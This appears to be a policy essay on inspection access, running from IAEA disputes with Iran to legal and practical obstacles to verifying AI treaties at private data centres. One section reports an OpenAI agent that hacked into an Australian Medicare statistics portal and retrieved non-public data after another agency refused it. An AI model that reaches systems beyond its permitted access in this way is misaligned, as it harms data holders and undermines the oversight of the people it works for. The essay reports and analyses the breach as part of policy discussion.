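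The biggest gap concerns 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which the IAEA last located at the bombed sites. Enriched further, it could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). On 15 November, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested that the inspectors' real purpose was probably to assess how well American weapons had worked.

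This fear has some basis. An inspector's account of which tunnels survived would help anyone planning another strike, as would an Iranian declaration of where the uranium is now. The IAEA must keep such information confidential, but if Iran's government doubts that it can, it would be taking a serious risk by cooperating. The Iranian news agency Mehr accuses the IAEA of leaking secrets to Israel, though its article offers no evidence.

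Grossi rejects security as a reason to stop inspections altogether. In September, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يحذر من «قلق خطير» بشأن منشآت إيران*, he pointed out that his teams work near the front line in Ukraine under arrangements negotiated with the people fighting there. He also said that Iran had not sent the report its agreement requires after an event that may have affected its nuclear material. If a site was inaccessible, Iran could at least have explained why. Security concerns justify delay and special precautions at the bombed sites much better than they justify silence about the undamaged ones.

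Iran says it is still meeting its obligations. The IAEA's Board disagreed, and in September 2026 it referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Russia and China can veto new measures there. In its November report, the IAEA did not accuse Iran of diverting the uranium, but concluded that it could not rule this out.

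By then Grossi was proposing a return in stages. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that on 18 November he called for "gradual, technical steps" that could build confidence towards a wider agreement. Iran is legally required to give the IAEA access without further conditions, but Grossi has to negotiate for it.

### Why some states still open the door

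A state has more power to keep a particular inspector out than to get one it prefers. If it rejects a French centrifuge expert, the IAEA still chooses and pays the replacement and decides what to report. Repeated rejections would also leave a record for the IAEA's Board of Governors. The greater danger is that a state rejects a few of the best inspectors and keeps enough of the others to claim that it is cooperating, as Iran did in 2023.

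The consequences of refusing an inspection depend much less on the wording of the agreement than on how other governments respond. The IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Security Council less than two months after Hans Blix requested a special inspection, but China, which can veto sanctions, opposed them in 1993. Iraq faced far worse consequences for obstructing inspectors because the Council had already imposed sanctions and several governments were willing to use force.

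A government also considers what it will gain by letting inspectors in. Iraq cooperated much more in the last months of Saddam Hussein's rule than it had in the 1990s, but the United States and Britain still invaded. Iran was still admitting inspectors when Israel attacked it. A government that expects to be attacked whatever it does has less reason to show inspectors its most valuable material.

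South Africa agreed to inspection because it expected to benefit. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. When President F. W. de Klerk revealed this in March 1993, he let the IAEA examine the former programme, including places and records that the safeguards agreement did not require South Africa to show. The IAEA found no sign that the country had kept any bombs. De Klerk's government wanted to end South Africa's isolation, and outside confirmation that the bombs were gone mattered more to it than the secrets it gave up. That same month, North Korea refused to open its two waste sites to the IAEA.

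## How do states and companies differ as parties to an access agreement?

South Africa's government could show inspectors its former nuclear weapons programme because it had run the programme itself. Private companies build most frontier AI models, so a government that promised foreign inspectors access to these models would have to get that access from the companies, by agreement or by law.

States and companies differ on most of the points that affect whether an inspection goes ahead:

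| Point | State | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the obligation | Treaty, or a Security Council decision | Contract, pledge or national law |
| Who can compel it | Other states, through sanctions or force | Courts and regulators wherever it operates |
| Cost of leaving | Sanctions, isolation, suspicion | Bad publicity if access was voluntary, a lost market if it was a condition |
| Reciprocity | Often admits inspectors so that rivals will too | Rarely gets to inspect a competitor |
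| Choice of inspector | May reject individuals, but an international body proposes them | Usually picks its own, unless a law gives the choice to an official |
| Remedies for breach | Adverse finding, referral to the Security Council, retaliation | Damages, fines, court orders |
| What it may keep secret | Military matters, often on its own judgment | Trade secrets, subject to a court's judgment |

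The biggest practical difference is that a court can force a company to comply, but nobody can force the United States or China to. A judge in San Francisco can order OpenAI to hand over a log and punish it for refusing. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and if the losing state ignores the judgment, the winner has to turn to the Security Council. After the court ruled for Nicaragua against the United States in 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. A company's promise can therefore be easier to enforce than a government's, provided that the company's own government wants to enforce it.

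Inspectors can lose access to a company in more ways than they can to a state. A state can leave a treaty, but it stays where it is and its neighbours can keep watching it. A developer can move its training to another country, go bankrupt, or sell its models to a buyer who never signed the evaluator's contract.

Reciprocity is also weaker between companies than between states. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections of the other's nuclear forces a year, and each accepted inspections partly so that it could inspect the other. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when each ran its alignment tests on the other's released models and published the results. But neither entered the other's offices or read its training records. Competitors that gave each other such access might also face problems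 under competition law.

### When the company is the stronger party

A small state may be unable to make a large company obey it. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news for its Australian users for about a week because the government planned to make it pay publishers. The government then amended the bill in ways that made it easier for Facebook to avoid the strictest rules, and Parliament passed it. An AI developer could likewise withdraw its models from a country that demanded their weights. The threat of withdrawal would be more serious for a country whose hospitals and ministries depended on the models.

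A company may also have the support of a powerful government. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. A small state that fined an American developer for refusing an inspection might face a trade dispute with the United States.

Some investment treaties allow a company to take a foreign state to arbitration. The tobacco company Philip Morris brought a claim against Uruguay in 2010 over its rules on cigarette packets. The company lost in 2016, but Uruguay had needed an American foundation's help with the legal costs. A foreign owner of a data centre could bring a similar claim if inspectors leaked its designs, and the prospect of years of arbitration might discourage a poor country from inspecting at all.

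### How a treaty promise reaches a company

An American signature on an AI treaty would not by itself oblige Microsoft to open a door. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty can bind the United States internationally without creating law that its courts will enforce. Britain also needs an act of Parliament before a treaty changes anyone's duties at home. A promise to admit inspectors usually reaches a company in four steps:

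1. The government joins the treaty.
2. The legislature passes a statute that lets officials bring the inspectors onto private property.
3. Officials notify the owner of a particular visit.
4. The owner consents, or a judge issues a warrant.

Congress has passed two laws of this kind for weapons inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, international inspectors can visit an American site only if the US government authorises it. Officials must send written notice and ask the person in charge for consent, which she may withhold "for any reason or no reason".

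If a facility's owner refuses a routine inspection, the US government can get an administrative warrant, the kind *Barlow's* allows for workplace safety visits, which is easier to obtain. For a challenge inspection, which another country demands, it needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The accusing country might have only a satellite photograph and an informant it won't name. If a judge found that evidence insufficient, the United States would have to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

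Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection can lead to a civil penalty, which Congress originally set at up to $25,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Knowing obstruction can also lead to up to a year in prison. An AI law would need much larger fines to deter a frontier developer, though its managers would probably take the threat of prison seriously.

The 1998 law also addresses the fear, which AI developers would share, that one inspection will lead to another. An FBI agent must accompany each international team, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join it. If the inspectors' carelessness destroys a trade secret, the company can sue the US government for compensation. Inspectors may not look at research data unless the convention requires it. This limit matters little at a chemical plant, where they mainly check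 equipment and stocks, but research data would be much of the evidence at an AI laboratory.

The President may also deny any inspection that he decides may threaten national security, although the convention gives members no right to refuse challenge inspections on that ground. The United States therefore agreed by treaty to challenge inspections that its own law lets the President refuse, and specialists warned that other countries would copy the exception.

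Congress passed the second law in 2006 to carry out the Additional Protocol, which lets the IAEA visit places that routine nuclear inspections don't cover. The owner may again refuse entry, and the government must then get a warrant. If the protocol allows two hours' notice or less, officials may enter without consent or a warrant, as far as the Fourth Amendment permits. The law keeps inspectors out of Defense and Energy Department sites of direct national security significance. It also excludes any inspector who comes from a country on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism.

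Other governments had accepted the national-security exclusion in the protocol itself. They gave up little by doing so, because everyone already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons. The same exclusion in an AI treaty could exempt the sites that other governments most wanted to inspect.

### Foreign inspectors at a data centre

Suppose the United States and China join a treaty that requires safety tests before any training run above a certain size. The treaty's agency sends five inspectors, one of them Chinese, to a data centre in Ohio. A property company owns the building, and a cloud company owns the chips. An AI developer rents most of the chips to train a model, and a hospital group and the Defense Department rent the rest. The inspectors want to attach a device to the network and compare the traffic with the developer's account of its training run.

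They need consent, or something that legally replaces it, from six parties.

**The US government** decides whether to accept each inspector and issue a visa. It could object to a Chinese engineer, and then to her replacement. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as exporting it to her country. Unless Congress exempted inspections, an employee who explained the developer's chips to her might need an export licence.

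The Defense Department will want to exclude its part of the building. If renting a few racks puts the whole building off limits, the government can shield any data centre that way. If the treaty excludes only those racks, the inspectors need to know that the racks aren't being used for the training run. They could check this from outside by measuring how much power the racks draw and counting the cables that connect them to the other machines.

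The property company controls the gate and has little reason to refuse entry, but a guard whose manager hasn't told him to expect the inspectors will keep them outside. A warrant solves this if it identifies the right premises.

The cloud company may admit the inspectors but object to their device, which could be used to spy on its customers or could crash an expensive run. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that police carried out a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car, so the statute and the warrant should both cover the device. Even with a warrant, the inspectors would need the company's engineers to show them which cable to tap.

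The developer holds the training records and the keys to the encrypted data. Without them, the inspectors may learn only that the chips are in use. The developer could argue that a demand for them was too broad or exposed trade secrets, and a judge might need weeks to decide. If a French developer kept its keys in Paris, an American order to hand them over might also conflict with French law.

The hospitals should be able to keep patients' records out of the inspection. The inspectors don't need those records, but somebody has to separate that traffic before the device captures it.

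During a week of argument, a developer could stop the run, copy the weights elsewhere or delete logs, so a judge should order everyone to preserve the records as soon as the notice arrives. Settling most of these questions beforehand would be better still. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this through facility agreements, which set the terms of inspection for particular plants. An AI treaty could require such an agreement for every large data centre, with cloud companies writing the same terms into their customers' contracts.

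If the developer won in court and the inspectors went home, the developer would have broken no law. China's complaint would be against the United States, which might have broken the treaty.

### A government with several roles

A government that regulates AI developers may also buy from them, own shares in them or build models itself. Each of these roles gives it a reason to discourage an inspection it would otherwise want.

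In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A customer that large can demand access in the contract. It can also punish a supplier. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued over the designation. A developer in such a dispute might reasonably fear that officials would use a safety inspection to pressure it. The Pentagon might also prefer not to publish evidence that a model it relies on is dangerous.

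Governments that invest in AI developers may gain or lose money from an inspector's findings. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, owns part of OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic, so neither the United Arab Emirates nor Qatar would be a neutral host for a treaty's inspectorate.

Some governments build models themselves. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi develops the Falcon models, and Swiss public universities released the Apertus model in 2025. When the state is the developer, its regulator must examine another part of the same government, and no company has a separate interest in resisting or inviting inspection. Switzerland at least has courts and a press that can criticise both the regulator and the developer.

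A state can direct a laboratory without owning it. Under China's Data Security Law of 2021, a company may not give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without the government's approval. A private Chinese developer would therefore need its government's permission to cooperate with many compulsory foreign investigations. The Chinese government could probably also act much faster than the US government in ordering a company to admit treaty inspectors. But if inspectors were turned away, foreigners would find it hard to tell whether the company or the state had something to hide.

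AI rules commonly exclude military and security work. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence and lets members exempt their security services. These exclusions depend on a system's use, but the same weights can answer a patient's questions and plan an air strike. If a treaty excluded every model with a military customer, most frontier developers could escape it. A treaty that covered the training of all large models but excluded details of their military use would leave a smaller gap.

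### Access across borders without a treaty

UK AISI needs American companies' agreement to test their models, but it doesn't need a treaty with Washington. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists a "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in British rules. A statute would help most with Google DeepMind, which is in London. Britain could pressure OpenAI through the company's British office and customers, but could not send officials into its San Francisco headquarters.

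The EU can make inspection a condition of selling there because few companies would give up a market of about 450 million people to avoid it.

Australia has a much smaller market. It also had a more immediate reason to want access, because one of OpenAI's agents had broken into a government system there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from nearly 100 pages of correspondence that the government released on 23 November. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

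OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and the message took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records, and offered a briefing and "supporting evidence".

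The offer was useful, but OpenAI would choose the evidence. Australia could examine its own server to learn what the agent did there, but the records of the agent's reasoning and earlier attempts were on OpenAI's machines in another country. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law and that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia's main computer-access offences depend on what a person knew and intended, which may explain why they are hard to apply to an autonomous agent.

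An Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. The company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) draws attention to Sam Altman's absence. OpenAI admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026). The committee can embarrass a foreign company by holding a hearing, but it has little power over an executive who stays in California.

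Six days later the committee sent its early advice to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

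That condition would have done nothing about the Medicare breach unless OpenAI had trained the agent in Australia, and companies can train elsewhere. The condition might also discourage companies from building data centres in Australia. Experts inside the companies might have helped more, because they could have heard about the breach in August. But placing them in San Francisco would require the companies' consent, American cooperation, or a penalty in Australia large enough to persuade the companies.

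In November the Australian government announced plans for a safety regulator that could penalize companies for refusing independent checks of their models or for failing to report cyber incidents quickly. It hopes to introduce the legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find qualified people to do them.

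Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that Australia currently lets companies decide whether to disclose incidents like the intrusion by an OpenAI agent. OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting. Reporting would burden them less than inspection, since a company writes its own reports. Australia would have more leverage over inspections if it acted with Britain, Japan and other countries, because companies would find it harder to leave their combined market.

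### Proposals for verifying an AI treaty

A treaty between rivals would need ways to check that both sides obey it. The least intrusive is to watch from outside. Satellites can photograph data centres and their power and cooling equipment without anyone's consent, and arms control treaties have often forbidden members to interfere with one another's satellites. But a photograph can't show whether a data centre is being used to train a dangerous model or to stream videos.

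Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced American chips sold abroad to report their location. Buyers would accept tracking as a condition of the sale, so the United States would not need a treaty. China can refuse by not buying the chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the chipmaker Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies were placing few orders for the more advanced H200 while China built up its own industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. As China makes more of its own chips, the United States can learn less by attaching conditions to its sales.

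*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that could reveal what chips are doing, including security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually use several largely independent methods, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. They also warn that much of the technology is unbuilt or untested.

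Nearly everyone in the Ohio example would have to consent to attached devices, but only once, when they are installed. Each government would also have to believe that the other's devices contained no spyware or hidden off switch. The two governments could design the devices jointly and take apart random samples. Features inside the chips would also need the manufacturer's cooperation, and countries that bought their chips from a rival would have reason to worry.

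Whistleblowers don't need their employer's consent to talk to a foreign body, but their government would have to promise not to prosecute them for disclosing what it might otherwise treat as state secrets. Few governments would find that promise easy to make, and outsiders would have little way to check whether an engineer in Hangzhou or Los Alamos believed it.

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than outside researchers think GPT-4 required in 2022. Governments would track AI chips, monitor even quite small clusters of them, and ban certain research. The United States and China would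 have to consent first, then impose the limits on companies whose business depends on exceeding them. The proposal fits the institute's view of the danger, but a government that considers the risk small has no reason to accept it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes states deterring one another from seizing a dangerous lead in AI by threatening to sabotage rival projects. This deterrence doesn't require a rival's consent, but it depends on accurate intelligence. A government might attack an ordinary data centre that it mistook for a secret project, and an inspection would be a much safer way to check.

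### What the United States and China have agreed

The Chinese and American governments held their first dialogue on AI at trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. The two sides' statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were nearly the same, except that the American one called the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese one called it AI.

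Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, said that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An inspectorate with power over American laboratories would presumably count as such a drift.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would let each side's experts learn from the other's methods without seeing a model. It could also prepare for inspections, since governments that measure danger differently would argue over any result. But each government may hold back its best tests for fear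 that the other would train its models to pass them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention inspection or verification. At the regional summit there that day, Trump opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes a friendly meeting without a major breakthrough.

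The next day Bessent said, more specifically, that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. This would go further than Xi and President Biden's 2024 statement, which concerned only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting refers to human control in general and doesn't mention military decisions. Bessent also didn't explain what counts as "major", or whether an officer who approves a hundred AI-chosen targets in a minute is taking part.

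*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how it would carry out the understanding. Checking compliance would be very hard even with inspectors. They could count missile launchers from a satellite photograph or a visit, but a weapon that waits for human approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other after the inspectors had left.

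The incident channel could be useful sooner, because neither country has to admit inspectors. But Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows of. OpenAI took almost two months to record the Medicare breach and another month to tell Australia. If one of OpenAI's agents got into a Chinese hospital's computers, the White House might have to wait just as long to hear about it.
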